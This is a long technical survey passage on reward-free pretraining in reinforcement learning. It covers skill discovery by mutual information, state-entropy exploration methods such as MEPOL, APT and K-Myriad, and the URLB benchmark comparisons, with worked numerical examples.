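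Adding more skills doesn't make the agent learn C. With three equally likely skills, as under DIAYN's fixed probabilities, learning A twice and B once gives a mutual information of 0.420, while learning A, B and C gives 0.313. *Task Adaptation from Skills* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case in which four equally likely skills end up as two identical pairs.

The limit of |S| skills doesn't prevent a simulated robot with continuous states from learning 50 of them. But corners can still be dropped, as C was, because any corner closer to the average than the skills in use gets no weight, however many states the environment has.

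Making skills distinguishable by their actions as well as their states does not necessarily help either. This raises the maximum number of skills to |S| × |A|, but the additional ones may differ only in their actions. In an example with three states and four actions, Eysenbach and colleagues found that the skills still covered only three of the six corners.

### Finding every corner

The smallest set of policies with one at every corner would contain a solution to every task. Eysenbach and colleagues knew of no practical algorithm for finding this set, but later work has produced two that find every corner in theory.

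Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, choose a series of reward functions and learn the best policy for each, until the collected policies include an optimal one for every reward that is a weighted sum of given features. With one feature for each state, this covers every reward that depends only on the state. Yang and colleagues point out that the collection may also include policies that lie between corners, so it can be larger than necessary.

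Their own algorithm, PWSEP, learns one policy at a time. Each new policy has to be as far as possible from every mixture of the previous ones, which guarantees that it lies at a new corner. Distance is measured as Wasserstein distance, the least total effort needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability between states. PWSEP therefore takes as many rounds as there are corners, which could be over a million in the example with 10 states. In a continuous maze, the last skill PWSEP learned moved away from the others instead of entering an unexplored branch. Yang and colleagues suggest that it was stuck in a local optimum.

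They also propose a simpler objective, WSEP, the sum of the Wasserstein distances between all pairs of skills. If moving probability between any two states takes the same effort, skills A, B and C score 3.5, while A, A and B score 3.4. WSEP therefore keeps C, although Yang and colleagues show that it can miss corners in other environments.

### The average as a starting point

The positive result, Theorem 4.1 of Eysenbach and colleagues, concerns the average occupancy of the skills and not the skills themselves. An agent begins with some state distribution *q* and then learns the reward *r*. It moves to a new achievable distribution *d*, at a total cost of

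regret + D(d‖q).

The regret is the gap between the average reward under the best policy and under *d*. The divergence is the penalty for adapting, and grows as the agent moves away from its starting point. The agent chooses *d* to minimise the sum of the two, and an adversary who knows *q* chooses *r* to make that minimum as large as possible. The theorem is that the best *q* against this adversary is the average occupancy of skills that maximise mutual information, and that the sum then equals the mutual information.

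The proof starts from the fact that, whatever the reward, the agent can move all the way to the best policy, d⁺. Its regret is then 0, so its total loss is D(d⁺‖q). The adversary therefore cannot force a loss greater than the divergence of the furthest policy from *q*. It can force exactly that loss by taking d⁺ to be the furthest policy and setting r(s) = log(d⁺(s)/q(s)). With this reward, stopping short of d⁺ adds more to the regret than it removes from the divergence. The best starting point is thus the one whose furthest policy is as near as possible.

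Pushing skills apart finds such a point because the agent gains by adopting any policy that is further from the average than its current skills. Adopting that policy as a skill pulls the average towards it. The process ends when no policy is further from the average than the skills in use.

The table compares four starting points in the small example. Each entry is the penalty, in nats, for moving all the way from a starting point to a policy.

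| Starting point | To A | To B | To C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.457 | 0.746 | 2.457 |
| C | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0 | 0.479 |
| Average of A, B and C | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.008 | 0.465 |
| Average of A and B | 0.463 | 0.463 | 0.021 | 0.463 |

The table also shows that the negative and positive results have the same cause. The agent drops C because C is close to the average, which also makes it easy to reach from there. In general, any corner that the skills miss is no further from the average than the skills are.

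The best starting point may be only slightly better than an untrained one. In this environment, an agent that picks its actions at random starts at the average of A, B and C, and its worst case is only 0.002 nats above the minimum. The difference is large in the 20-step combination lock. If advancing from the last place keeps the agent there and γ is 0.99, the policy that always advances is about 11.8 nats from an agent acting at random. No policy is more than log 21, or 3.04 nats, from the best starting point, because mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of states.

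### What the proof takes for granted

Later tasks are unlikely to come from an adversary. If nine tasks in ten rewarded only the third state and an adversary chose the tenth, the average penalty would be 0.048 nats when starting from C, compared with 0.065 when starting from the average of A and B. An agent that knew roughly which tasks to expect could therefore choose a better starting point than the theorem's.

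*Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) considers average performance over random rewards instead of the worst case. The agent summarises each reward as a short list of numbers and immediately runs a policy prepared for that list. Each policy that maximises the average is still the best one for some particular reward, so these policies are no broader than before. For example, if the agent can reach any state and stay there, and its summary is a single number, the best strategy under a broad class of random rewards is to compare the rewards at two states and go to the better one. Ollivier also shows that VISR, an existing method that learns skills through mutual information, comes close to maximising this average when the rewards of different states are independent. The analysis does not cover which starting point is best for fine-tuning.

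The penalty for adaptation is also unrealistic. It depends only on how far the state distribution moves, as if the agent could adjust that distribution directly. Eysenbach and colleagues describe this as a very strong, hypothetical learning algorithm, because a real agent changes the weights of its policy and has to explore to find out how this changes its state distribution. In the small example, the penalty for moving from the average of A and B to C is only 0.021 nats. But C consists entirely of an action that neither A nor B ever takes. An agent that starts by mixing A and B has never tried this action and will not discover its value unless something else makes it explore. The untrained agent, which ranks slightly lower under the theorem, tries the action on a third of its steps.

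The guarantee also requires the skills to maximise mutual information over everything the environment allows. Skills at the true optimum visit every reachable state at least occasionally, because an average occupancy of 0 in any such state would be infinitely far from the occupancy of a policy that goes there. The skills that Campos and colleagues trained in their maze mostly stayed in the first room, so the guarantee does not apply to their average. It also does not strictly cover DIAYN or METRA, since neither maximises mutual information exactly.

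Eysenbach and colleagues treat each skill as a separate policy with its own weights, able to represent any behaviour. In practice, one network usually produces all the skills, and it may be unable to represent some state distributions. This would leave holes in the polytope or split it into separate regions. Eysenbach and colleagues leave open how this affects the number of skills and their average state distribution.

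### Fine-tuning from a single skill

The theorem gives no guarantee for ordinary fine-tuning, which usually starts from one skill, as when DIAYN selects the best one for the task. In the small example, every policy is within 0.463 nats of the average occupancy, but B is 2.457 nats from A. An agent can reproduce the average occupancy by drawing a random skill for each episode, but this does not give it a single set of weights to fine-tune. The guarantee is also in nats rather than rewarded steps, so it cannot show that fine-tuning will be faster than training from scratch.

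Yang and colleagues analyse the more realistic case in which the agent starts from the skill nearest to the task's best policy. They measure the divergence in the opposite direction, from the skill to that policy. By this measure, C is 0.479 nats from either skill but only 0.017 from their average. A corner can therefore be close to the average of the skills but far from every individual skill.

Their main result compares sets of skills that tie for the highest mutual information. Such ties can occur without the regularity condition. For each skill, they measure how much a state reveals about whether the agent is using that skill or any other, and they call the lowest value in the set LSEPIN. If two tied sets share a skill, the set in which that skill is easier to recognise has a smaller upper bound on the cost of the tasks furthest from that skill. Extending this to the worst case over all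 tasks requires further assumptions, including a large number of states and tasks whose best policies are far from the average. These results give no lower bound on cost, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller cost.

Greater separation between skills can make adaptation harder. Yang and colleagues give an example with four corners and two skills, where placing the skills at the two corners furthest apart leaves the remaining corners further from the skills, on average, than placing them at a closer pair.

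They also trained agents to control the simulated ant and compared these measures with performance on a later navigation task. LSEPIN, calculated from the full state, had a correlation of 0.95 with performance, against 0.92 for mutual information. These correlations come from only three agents, one of which had random weights, and three agents are too few to show that LSEPIN predicts performance better.

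## Spreading visits over many states, with one policy or fifty

Skills that an observer can tell apart may still leave most of an environment unexplored, as Campos and colleagues found in their maze. A more direct approach is to reward the agent for spreading its visits evenly. The usual measure of evenness is state entropy, H(d), the entropy of the policy's occupancy. With *N* states, it reaches its maximum, log *N*, only if the policy visits every state equally often. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, proposed maximizing state entropy as a goal for an agent without a reward and gave an algorithm that provably comes close to the best achievable value. Researchers still use this objective for pretraining. For example, *SEMDICE* (2025) trains a single policy on it from stored experience.

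### A reward that changes as the agent explores

No fixed reward is enough to maximise state entropy, because every reward on states has an optimal policy at a corner of the polytope of occupancies, while the most even occupancy usually lies inside it. Hazan and colleagues also proved that state entropy is not a concave function of the policy's action probabilities, so averaging two good policies can give a worse one.

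Suppose an agent moves left or right twice and ends in one of three cells. It reaches the middle cell by moving once in each direction. One policy starts by moving left a third of the time. After a left move it always goes left again, and after a right move it picks either direction equally often. It ends in each cell a third of the time, and so does its mirror image. But a policy that averages their action probabilities at each step ends in each outer cell 3/8 of the time and in the middle cell only 1/4 of the time. An agent that tosses a coin before each episode to choose one of the two original policies, and follows it throughout, still ends in each cell a third of the time.

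Hazan and colleagues' algorithm therefore builds a mixture of whole policies. In each round, the agent estimates *d*(*s*), the share of its current mixture's visits that go to each state *s*, and sets the reward there to roughly −log *d*(*s*). A state with 10% of the visits gets a reward of about 2.3, and one with 0.1% gets about 6.9. The agent then learns the best policy for these rewards and adds it to the mixture with a small weight.

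The number of rounds that guarantees a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. For a grid of 43 states and an accuracy of 0.1 nats, the bound is about 10 million rounds, and each round requires solving a new reinforcement-learning problem. The proof therefore shows that the method works eventually, but not that it is fast.

Estimating d(*s*) is also hard when there are many state variables, and the simulated ant has 29. Hazan and colleagues kept its horizontal position, compressed the other 27 variables into five random combinations, and divided the result into a grid of 16² × 15⁵ cells, or about 194 million. Each round's estimate used 100,000 visited states, so more than 99.9% of the cells had a count of zero. The ant did reach more distinct positions as the mixture grew, but with so few counts the reward provides little information about its joints.

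### Estimating entropy from distances

Where visits are sparse, a visited state's nearest neighbours are far away. In *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*, Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli (2020) used this fact in their method, MEPOL, to pretrain a single policy without counting visits or modelling their density.

Take *N* visited states and measure the distance *R* from each one to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. A ball of radius *R* around the state contains about *k* of the *N* samples. If its volume is *V*, the density there is roughly *k*/(*NV*). Entropy is the average of minus the logarithm of the density, which gives the estimate

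H ≈ average of log(NV/k) + log k − ψ(k).

Here ψ is the digamma function, and the last two terms correct a bias. For *k* = 1, the correction is 0.58.

Suppose an agent has visited five positions in a corridor 10 metres long, and *k* is 1. On a line, the "ball" is an interval of length 2*R*.

| Visited positions (metres) | Distance to nearest neighbour | Estimated entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2 for all five | 3.57 |
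| 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 9 | 0.5 for four, 6.5 for the last | 2.70 |

In the first row every interval is 4 metres long, so the estimate is log(5 × 4) + 0.58. In the second row, four positions contribute log 5, or 1.61, and the isolated one contributes log 65, or 4.17. Their average is 2.12, and adding the correction of 0.58 gives 2.70. A uniform distribution over the corridor has an entropy of log 10, or 2.30, so five samples are too few for an accurate value. The estimate still ranks the two sets correctly, and its bias disappears as the number of samples grows.

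With *k* = 1, two nearly identical states would each contribute a very large negative logarithm. Using more neighbours avoids this. Mutti and colleagues used between 4 and 50.

The distances between recorded states are fixed, so they cannot be used directly to calculate how changing the policy would alter the entropy. MEPOL weights each recorded state by how likely the changed policy would be to take the actions that led there. It adjusts the policy to increase the weighted entropy estimate, stops when the new policy has moved a set distance from the old one, and collects new data.

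After 20 million steps with the ant, MEPOL reached an entropy of 3.67 over a coarse grid of positions. The mixture method of Hazan and colleagues reached 1.92, barely above the 1.86 from random actions. Hazan and colleagues reported better results, but they counted all the states the agent visited during training, whereas Mutti and colleagues counted a single batch from the trained policies.

They then fine-tuned MEPOL's policies on tasks that gave a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The ant had to turn itself upright, jump, or travel 7 units from its starting point, and a simulated humanoid had to stand up. The fine-tuning algorithm, TRPO, explores only through random variation in its actions. Starting from MEPOL's policy, it learned much faster than five agents trained from scratch, three of which received exploration bonuses. The pretrained ant already succeeded at turning itself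 upright before fine-tuning. The comparison covers 8 runs and does not count the pretraining steps.

### Which distance to use

Nearest neighbours depend on how the agent measures distance. With a limited number of samples, the coordinate with the widest numerical range largely determines which states are neighbours, and the agent may learn to vary that coordinate and neglect the others. The choice of units would not matter if the agent could calculate entropy exactly, because measuring one coordinate in centimetres instead of metres adds the same constant, log 100, to every policy's entropy.

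A non-linear change to the representation alters even the exact objective. If a learned representation stretches one room to fill half of the space, an agent that covers this space evenly will spend half its time in that room. "Even coverage" is therefore defined only relative to a chosen representation.

Mutti and colleagues chose by hand which state variables' entropy to maximise. They left out velocities, which changed abruptly, and noted that increasing the entropy of some variables can reduce that of others. For the ant's travelling task, they pretrained on horizontal position alone. Policies pretrained on more variables also did well on this task but learned it more slowly, so part of the speed-up came from knowing what kind of task would follow.

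### Learning the distance from images

Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, extended the nearest-neighbour method to agents that see only images. Their method, APT, trains an encoder to turn each image into a short list of numbers, *z*. During training, two randomly altered copies of an image should produce similar lists, while different images should produce different ones. The agent then receives the reward

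r = log(1 + average of ‖z − z′‖ⁿ),

where *z*′ runs over the *k* nearest neighbours of *z* and *n* is the length of the list. In the corridor example, with *k* = 1 and position as the representation, the isolated state at 9 metres would earn log 7.5, or 2.01, and each of the clustered ones log 1.5, or 0.41.

APT looks for neighbours in a random batch from the replay buffer, so an ordinary actor-critic algorithm can learn from old experience. But the buffer also contains states that earlier versions of the policy visited. The final policy may not visit all of them, even if the buffer's states are evenly spread.

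Liu and Abbeel used their method, APT, to pretrain agents on three simulated robots from DeepMind Control, a set of standard control tasks, for 5 million steps without a task reward. They then fine-tuned the agents and compared them with DrQ trained from scratch. DrQ, the algorithm on which they built APT, learns from images and randomly altered copies of them. APT learned faster and reached higher scores on every task they tested, averaged over 3 runs. The advantage was greatest on tasks with sparse rewards, such as jumping above a set height. An agent pretrained for the same 5 million steps with a bonus for rarely seen images did no better than DrQ from scratch, so the length of pretraining alone does not explain the result.

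The Atari experiments used 250 million steps without reward, followed by 100,000 steps with the game's reward. The table gives scores on 26 games, where 0% is random play and 100% is an expert human's score.

| Agent | Reward-free steps | Median score | Mean score | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | None | 26.8% | 35.7% | 2 |
| SPR | None | 41.5% | 70.4% | 7 |
| APT | 250 million | 47.5% | 69.6% | 7 |

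Compared with DrQ, pretraining helped considerably. But SPR, a more elaborate algorithm that learns to predict its own future representations, did about as well as APT without any pretraining. So whether pretraining beats training from scratch can depend on which algorithm it is compared with, though pretraining might also improve SPR.

The benefit also varied between games. APT scored below DrQ on at least seven of the 26, including Road Runner and Kangaroo, and below random play on two. Liu and Abbeel suggest that the pretrained critic is less suited to a task whose rewards differ greatly in scale from the pretraining reward.

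Replacing APT's nearest neighbours with random ones lowered the median from 47.5% to 20.8%, below DrQ. Using a randomly initialised encoder that never changed lowered it to 33.2%. A poor measure of distance can therefore still be useful, provided the agent uses it to find states unlike the others. In Ms Pac-Man, APT reached about 27 times as many distinct states as an agent pretrained only to stay alive. Copying the last layers of the actor and critic, rather than restarting them from random weights, raised APT's score on the game Alien from 1,755 to 2,615.

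Laskin and colleagues later included APT in their benchmark, where it had the same training budget as its competitors.

### Covering everything in one episode

A policy can have high state entropy on average and still explore poorly in individual episodes. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, describe an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough time to walk through both. With a memoryless policy, which chooses actions from the current state alone, the agent's choice in the middle cannot depend on which room it has already visited. The best such policy chooses a room at random each time. Over many episodes the agent visits both rooms equally, but in half of them it walks through the same room twice.

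If each room has 10 states and the middle is not counted, an episode that covers both rooms has an entropy of log 20, or 3.00, and one that repeats a room has log 10, or 2.30. The memoryless policy averages 2.65 per episode, although its occupancy over all episodes has the full entropy of 3.00. An agent that remembers which room it has visited gets 3.00 every time. The problem grows with the number of rooms. With ten rooms and time for ten visits, an agent that chooses at random misses any given room in 35% of episodes.

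Memory makes no difference to how often a policy can visit each state, averaged over many episodes. Hazan and colleagues cite a standard result that for any policy with memory, there is a memoryless one with the same average visit frequencies, or occupancy. In each state, the memoryless policy takes each action as often as the original does there on average. It does not match which states occur together in one episode.

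Mutti and colleagues proved that a deterministic policy with memory can always achieve the best coverage within an episode. A memoryless policy does worse when the best action depends on which states the agent has already visited. They also proved that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with episode length.

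Mutti and colleagues computed exact solutions for two environments with three states each and episodes of 9 or 10 steps. In a simplified version of the two rooms, remembering one previous state was enough. In the other environment, an agent had to move against a current to reach the last state, and balancing its visits afterwards required the entire history. They suggest approximations such as a short memory window or a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step.

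MEPOL had already shown that episode length matters. In a continuous environment with four rooms, a policy trained to cover as much as possible in 200 steps concentrated on places easy to reach. When it ran for longer, it covered the rooms less evenly than policies trained on longer episodes.

### Several policies in place of memory

An agent can also avoid repeating a room if it has two policies, one for each room. Neither needs a memory, and one episode with each covers both rooms. De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues (2025) apply this idea in *Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents* to simulators that run many copies of an environment at once. They train several policies to maximise the entropy of their combined visits, instead of running the same policy in every copy.

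For *m* policies used equally often, with average occupancy d̄, this joint entropy is

H(d̄) = average of H(dᵢ) + average of D(dᵢ‖d̄).

The average divergence on the right is the mutual information between a state and the policy that reached it, the same quantity that skill-learning methods maximise. It reaches its maximum of log *m* when no two policies visit the same state. In the two-room example, each policy has an entropy of 2.30, and their divergence adds log 2, or 0.69, for a total of 3.00.

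Unlike mutual information alone, joint entropy is low for two policies that stand still in opposite corners, at only 0.69. It also doesn't require the policies to differ, because if one policy can cover every state evenly, two copies of it score as high as two policies that specialize in different states.

De Paola and colleagues tested 2, 4 and 6 policies in grids of 43 states. Together the policies reached more states, and visited them more evenly, than one policy with the same number of episodes. A separate agent then learned from one episode per policy, with a reward of 1 at a chosen goal. It succeeded on many more goals than an agent that learned from the same number of episodes from the single policy. These results come from 5 runs in small grids, where an agent can count visits exactly.

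### Fifty heads on one trunk

*K-Myriad* (De Paola, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) trains up to 50 policies to control a simulated ant from 62 observed quantities. Because 50 separate networks would take too much memory on a graphics processor, K-Myriad passes every observation through a shared two-layer trunk and then through a small separate head for each policy. Each head outputs the mean and spread of the forces to apply at the ant's eight joints.

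In each round, 1,000 copies of the ant run for 600 steps. K-Myriad pools the visited states and estimates their joint entropy from the distance between each state and its fifth-nearest neighbour. That neighbour may come from a different head, so a head increases the joint entropy by going where the other heads do not. The method then updates the trunk and all the heads to increase the estimate. After 200 rounds, the ants have taken 120 million steps.

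De Paola and colleagues compared 1, 10 and 50 heads on four terrains: empty ground, a maze of corridors, stepped pyramids, and uneven caves. They kept the number of ants at 1,000, so a single head learned from 1,000 journeys per round, each of 10 heads from 100, and each of 50 heads from 20. They ran every combination four times.

The single policy reached the highest entropy on empty ground. Ten heads came close, while 50 improved more slowly. When De Paola and colleagues extended training to 600 million steps, the single policy still led, but by a smaller margin. In the maze, maps of visited positions also showed broader coverage with 1 or 10 heads than with 50. Fifty heads reached the highest entropy on the pyramids and in the caves, and with fewer samples.

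De Paola and colleagues attribute the slower learning on easy terrain to the small number of journeys per head. In support, 10 heads reached a higher entropy when they had more journeys in total. They argue that varied behaviour outweighs this disadvantage on difficult terrain, because the ant has to climb or descend as well as travel.

A single memoryless policy could match the joint occupancy of 50 heads if it were flexible enough and, in episodes of fixed length, could also take the time step into account, so the advantage of 50 heads cannot come from a higher theoretical limit. Each of K-Myriad's heads lacks that flexibility because, in a given state, it varies its actions around a single mean and cannot choose at random between two opposite movements. Several heads together can produce both movements because their means can differ. The 50-head runs also used a learning rate 2.5 times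 as high as the other runs, which may have affected the comparison.

De Paola and colleagues measured how different the heads became by estimating the KL divergence between the states each head visited and those the other heads visited.

| Terrain | Divergence, 10 heads | Divergence, 50 heads | Equivalent number of separate policies, 50 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.99 | 1.33 | At most 3.7 |
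| Maze | 0.60 | 1.02 | At most 2.7 |
| Pyramids | 0.53 | 0.88 | At most 2.4 |
| Caves | 0.88 | 1.04 | At most 2.8 |

The last column follows from the formula for joint entropy. A head's divergence from the average of all 50 heads, itself included, is at most 49/50 of its divergence from the others. On empty ground, differences between the heads therefore add at most 1.31 nats to the joint entropy. About 3.7 (*e*¹·³¹) policies with no states in common would add the same amount, so the 50 heads overlap heavily. Some overlap is unavoidable because every ant starts from the same state, and estimates of divergence from samples are imprecise.

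The 50 heads differed most on empty ground, where a single policy had better coverage. Policies that diverge more therefore do not always cover more together.

### From fifty heads to one task

To test whether this pretraining speeds up later learning, De Paola and colleagues gave the ant a goal somewhere in a ring around its starting point. It received a reward of 1 for coming within a metre of the goal and 0 otherwise. They ran several episodes with each of the 50 heads, kept the head with the highest success rate, and fine-tuned it for 10 million steps with PPO, a widely used policy-learning algorithm. They compared this with fine-tuning the single pretrained policy and with training from random weights.

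Both pretrained agents clearly outperformed one that started from random weights. The agent that started from the best of 50 heads learned faster at first, but finished about level with the one that started from the single policy. De Paola and colleagues explain that the chosen head already goes near the goal, whereas the single policy moves so randomly that it learns slowly at first. The single policy's more varied experience helps later, when the chosen head has become more predictable.

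Both pretrained agents may have had an advantage over random weights because they could already walk, rather than because their pretraining covered many states. An untrained ant has to learn to walk before it can reach any goal. Pretraining an ant to walk in only one direction would have shown how much of the benefit comes from walking alone.

Choosing the best head probably accounts for most of the early difference between the two pretrained agents. Suppose the goal may lie in any of eight directions. A single policy that picks a random direction each episode goes the right way an eighth of the time. Eight heads that each take a different direction also average an eighth, but the best one goes the right way every time. More generally, if the heads' joint occupancy equals that of a single policy, their average return on any task that rewards states equals that policy's return, so a head picked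 at random would start no better on average.

The heads still need to differ, because choosing among 50 identical policies would gain nothing. De Paola and colleagues did not fine-tune a randomly picked head, which would have measured how much the choice contributes. For the comparison with random weights, they also trained several randomly initialised heads and kept the one that performed best, so having a choice cannot by itself explain why the pretrained agents did better.

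The PPO settings also differed. The pretrained agents made smaller updates and received no bonus for random actions, which was meant to protect what they had learned. De Paola and colleagues write that they also reduced the policy's learning rate for the pretrained agents, but they list the same value, 0.00001, for all three agents. If the agent without pretraining used such a low rate, it may have learned more slowly than it could have.

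De Paola and colleagues pretrained two policies in a small maze, then fine-tuned each to reach the same goal. The policies learned opposite routes, which could be useful if one route later became blocked.

### What pretraining and selection cost

Pretraining took 120 million steps, 12 times as many as fine-tuning on one goal. Within the test's 10 million steps per goal, pretraining can save at most 10 million, so it would take at least 12 goals to save as many steps as pretraining used. Pretraining could save more on goals that take much longer to learn without it. After 15 million steps, an agent without pretraining did well on goals within 4.5 metres but still poorly on more distant ones. De Paola and colleagues did not train that agent for 130 million steps, the total that a pretrained agent had used by the end of its first task.

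Pretraining's overhead looks much smaller in minutes. On empty ground, pretraining took about 40 minutes, and 10 million steps of PPO took about 25. Pretraining could therefore make up its 40 minutes after two goals if it saved most of the time spent on each.

Training 50 heads took about as long as training one and used the same number of steps, so the main extra work is choosing a head for each new goal. To do this, De Paola and colleagues ran multiple episodes per head, but they don't say how many. Running 300 ants at once, as in fine-tuning, would give each head six episodes and use 180,000 steps, or 1.8% of the steps allotted to fine-tuning. Six episodes may be too few when success is rare. A head that reaches the goal in 10% of its episodes would fail all six more than half the time, and the agent might then choose a worse head.

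## Eight methods compared under one procedure

The original experiments with DIAYN, MEPOL and APT used different learning algorithms, tasks and amounts of pretraining, so nobody could rank the methods from those results. Laskin and colleagues built the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB) to allow a direct comparison. They ran eight pretraining methods with the same learning algorithm and changed only the intrinsic reward and the networks needed to calculate it.

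The benchmark has three simulated bodies. The Walker is a two-legged robot confined to a vertical plane, and its tasks are to stand, walk, run and flip. The Quadruped moves in three dimensions and has to stand, walk, run and jump. The Jaco arm has six joints and a three-fingered gripper, and each of its four tasks is to reach a different target. An agent pretrains on one body and then learns that body's four tasks separately.

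Every experiment has two versions. In one, the agent receives its exact state, such as the angle of each joint, and learns with DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm. In the other, it receives camera images and learns with DrQ-v2, a version of DDPG for images. Comparing the two helps to separate learning how to behave from learning to interpret images.

Laskin and colleagues saved four snapshots of each agent during pretraining, the last after 2 million steps without reward, and fine-tuned each snapshot for 100,000 steps. Across two kinds of input, 12 tasks, eight methods and 10 random seeds, this makes 7,680 fine-tuning runs.

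Laskin and colleagues divided each final score by the reference score from 2 million steps of direct training. For example, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022) lists a reference score of 796 for running with the Walker. An agent that learned to run from images without pretraining scored 41, or 5% of the reference. Without this division, the Jaco arm would hardly affect the average, because its reference scores are only about 200. Laskin and colleagues would consider the benchmark solved at an average near 100%.

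### Rewards for what the agent cannot predict

Three of the eight methods reward the agent for experience that its own networks predict badly. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) trains a network *g* to predict the next state from the current state and action. If φ is the encoder, the reward is proportional to the squared error:

r = ‖g(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖².

The error shrinks as the network learns, so familiar places gradually stop giving a reward and the agent moves on. Random events can trap the agent, which is known as the noisy TV problem. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step. The best prediction is 0.5, which always has a squared error of 0.25, so an agent can earn a reward of 0.25 per step forever by watching the screen.

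Disagreement trains five such networks and uses the variance of their predictions as the reward. Early in training, their predictions for the screen might be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which have a variance of 0.08. After enough training they all predict 0.5, so the variance is 0, although each prediction is still wrong by 0.5.

Random Network Distillation (RND) trains a network to reproduce the output of a second network, whose random weights never change, from the agent's observation. The trained network is accurate only on observations like those it has trained on, so its error measures novelty and serves as the reward. Because RND predicts a fixed output for each observation rather than the next state, a screen that alternates between two pictures soon stops giving a reward. A screen with endless new pictures would still distract the agent, and Laskin and colleagues list RND among the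 methods with this weakness.

The other five methods use state entropy, skills, or both.

| Method | Family | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|---|
| ICM | Prediction error | A next state unlike the predicted one |
| Disagreement | Prediction error | A next state on which five predictions differ |
| RND | Prediction error | An observation whose random-network output is hard to reproduce |
| APT | State entropy | A state far from its nearest neighbours in a random batch |
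| ProtoRL | State entropy | A state far from the nearest of 512 cluster centres |
| SMM | Skills | A state that the current skill rarely visits but that still identifies it |
| DIAYN | Skills | A state that identifies the current skill |
| APS | Skills | A state far from its neighbours that also fits the current skill |

Rewards for prediction error and state entropy often lead an agent to the same places. They differ in places the agent has rarely visited but can already predict, such as the far side of an empty floor. A state-entropy method still rewards going there, while ICM, which rewards prediction error, gives almost no reward.

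### The scores

No method solved the benchmark. The best ones reached 40–70% of the reference scores.

With state inputs, training from scratch was competitive with most methods. On the Walker's walking task, an agent trained from scratch scored 748, while agents pretrained for 2 million steps scored 713 with ICM, 782 with Disagreement, 828 with RND and 759 with APT. Pretraining helped the Quadruped much more. On its jumping task, the score rose from 236 without pretraining to 668 with Disagreement and 590 with RND. Laskin and colleagues name APT and ProtoRL as the leading methods with state inputs, but on this task APT scored only 462 and ProtoRL 425.

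Pretraining helped more when agents learned from images. Rajeswar and colleagues report that agents trained from scratch averaged 18% of the reference, while those pretrained with Disagreement, which they call the best of the eight methods on images, averaged 39%. All of that gain came from the Walker and the Jaco arm. On the Quadruped, agents pretrained with Disagreement averaged 197 points, fewer than the 224 for agents trained from scratch.

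APT did worse than training from scratch on all eight image-based Walker and Quadruped tasks. On walking, for example, APT scored 35 and training from scratch scored 141. Liu and Abbeel reported clear gains from APT on similar tasks, but they pretrained for 5 million steps and trained the encoder to match altered copies of the same image. In the benchmark, APT's encoder learns by predicting the next state and the action that led to it. ProtoRL, which also rewards distance between states but learns its representation by clustering, scored 297 on walking. APT therefore probably failed more because of how it measures distance than because it maximises state entropy.

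Skill methods did worst overall. On the Jaco arm's top-left target, DIAYN scored 11 from state inputs after 2 million steps of pretraining, while an agent without pretraining scored 116. Laskin and colleagues suggest that these methods have too few skills to describe everything the body can do. Their version of DIAYN has 16 skills, and the easiest skills to tell apart may be different ways of lying on the ground.

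DIAYN had earlier succeeded with the hopper without facing this problem, because an episode ended whenever the robot fell. In *CIC*, Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested how much this rule matters by giving one agent a constant reward of 1 per step. When falling ended the episode, this agent scored higher on the hopping task than DIAYN, which scored higher than ICM. When every episode lasted 1,000 steps, DIAYN and the constant-reward agent scored almost nothing. ICM did better, but no agent scored above 3. Some of the hopping that Eysenbach and colleagues credited to diverse skills may therefore have come from ending episodes when the robot fell.

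### Why longer pretraining often failed to help

Laskin and colleagues plotted the score against the length of pretraining for each combination of method family, body and kind of input. In 9 of these 18 comparisons, longer pretraining brought no improvement or made the score worse. They considered this perhaps the biggest drawback of current methods.

The averages hide large differences between methods and bodies. The table gives the mean score over each body's four tasks, from state inputs.

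| Pretraining reward | Quadruped, after 100,000 steps | Quadruped, after 2 million | Jaco arm, after 100,000 steps | Jaco arm, after 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 265 | 203 | 146 | 120 |
| Disagreement | 286 | 673 | 145 | 128 |
| RND | 315 | 671 | 148 | 113 |
| APT | 307 | 464 | 144 | 113 |
| None (from scratch) | 254 | 254 | 100 | 100 |

On the Quadruped, all the methods except ICM improved with longer pretraining, and two of them more than doubled their scores.

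On the Jaco arm, all four methods did much better than training from scratch after 100,000 steps of pretraining, but by 2 million steps that advantage had shrunk by between 38% (Disagreement) and 73% (RND).

One explanation is that the intrinsic reward keeps changing, so the final policy depends on what happened to be novel last. *EUCLID* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2022) compared Jaco policies after 100,000, 500,000 and 2 million steps and found that each covered a different region. Only the 500,000-step policy helped with the later task, because it happened to move around the target area. This explains why scores go up and down, but it doesn't by itself explain why all four methods decline on the same body. Pratticò and colleagues similarly note that a method can discover many states and still end with a policy that seldom visits most of them.

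Schubert, Benjamins and colleagues (2022), in *POLTER*, tried to limit this drift. They saved copies of the policy during pretraining and penalised the current policy for moving away from a mixture of them. They based this on a theorem by Eysenbach and colleagues, in which the average of many behaviours is the best starting point against an adversary. Across the prediction-error and state-entropy methods, the penalty raised the typical benchmark score by 19%, and by 40% in the best case. It did not improve exploration, which supports the idea that the final policy is a poor starting point even when pretraining has explored well. But the penalty also keeps the policy closer to its early, less specialised behaviour, which alone may help on some tasks.

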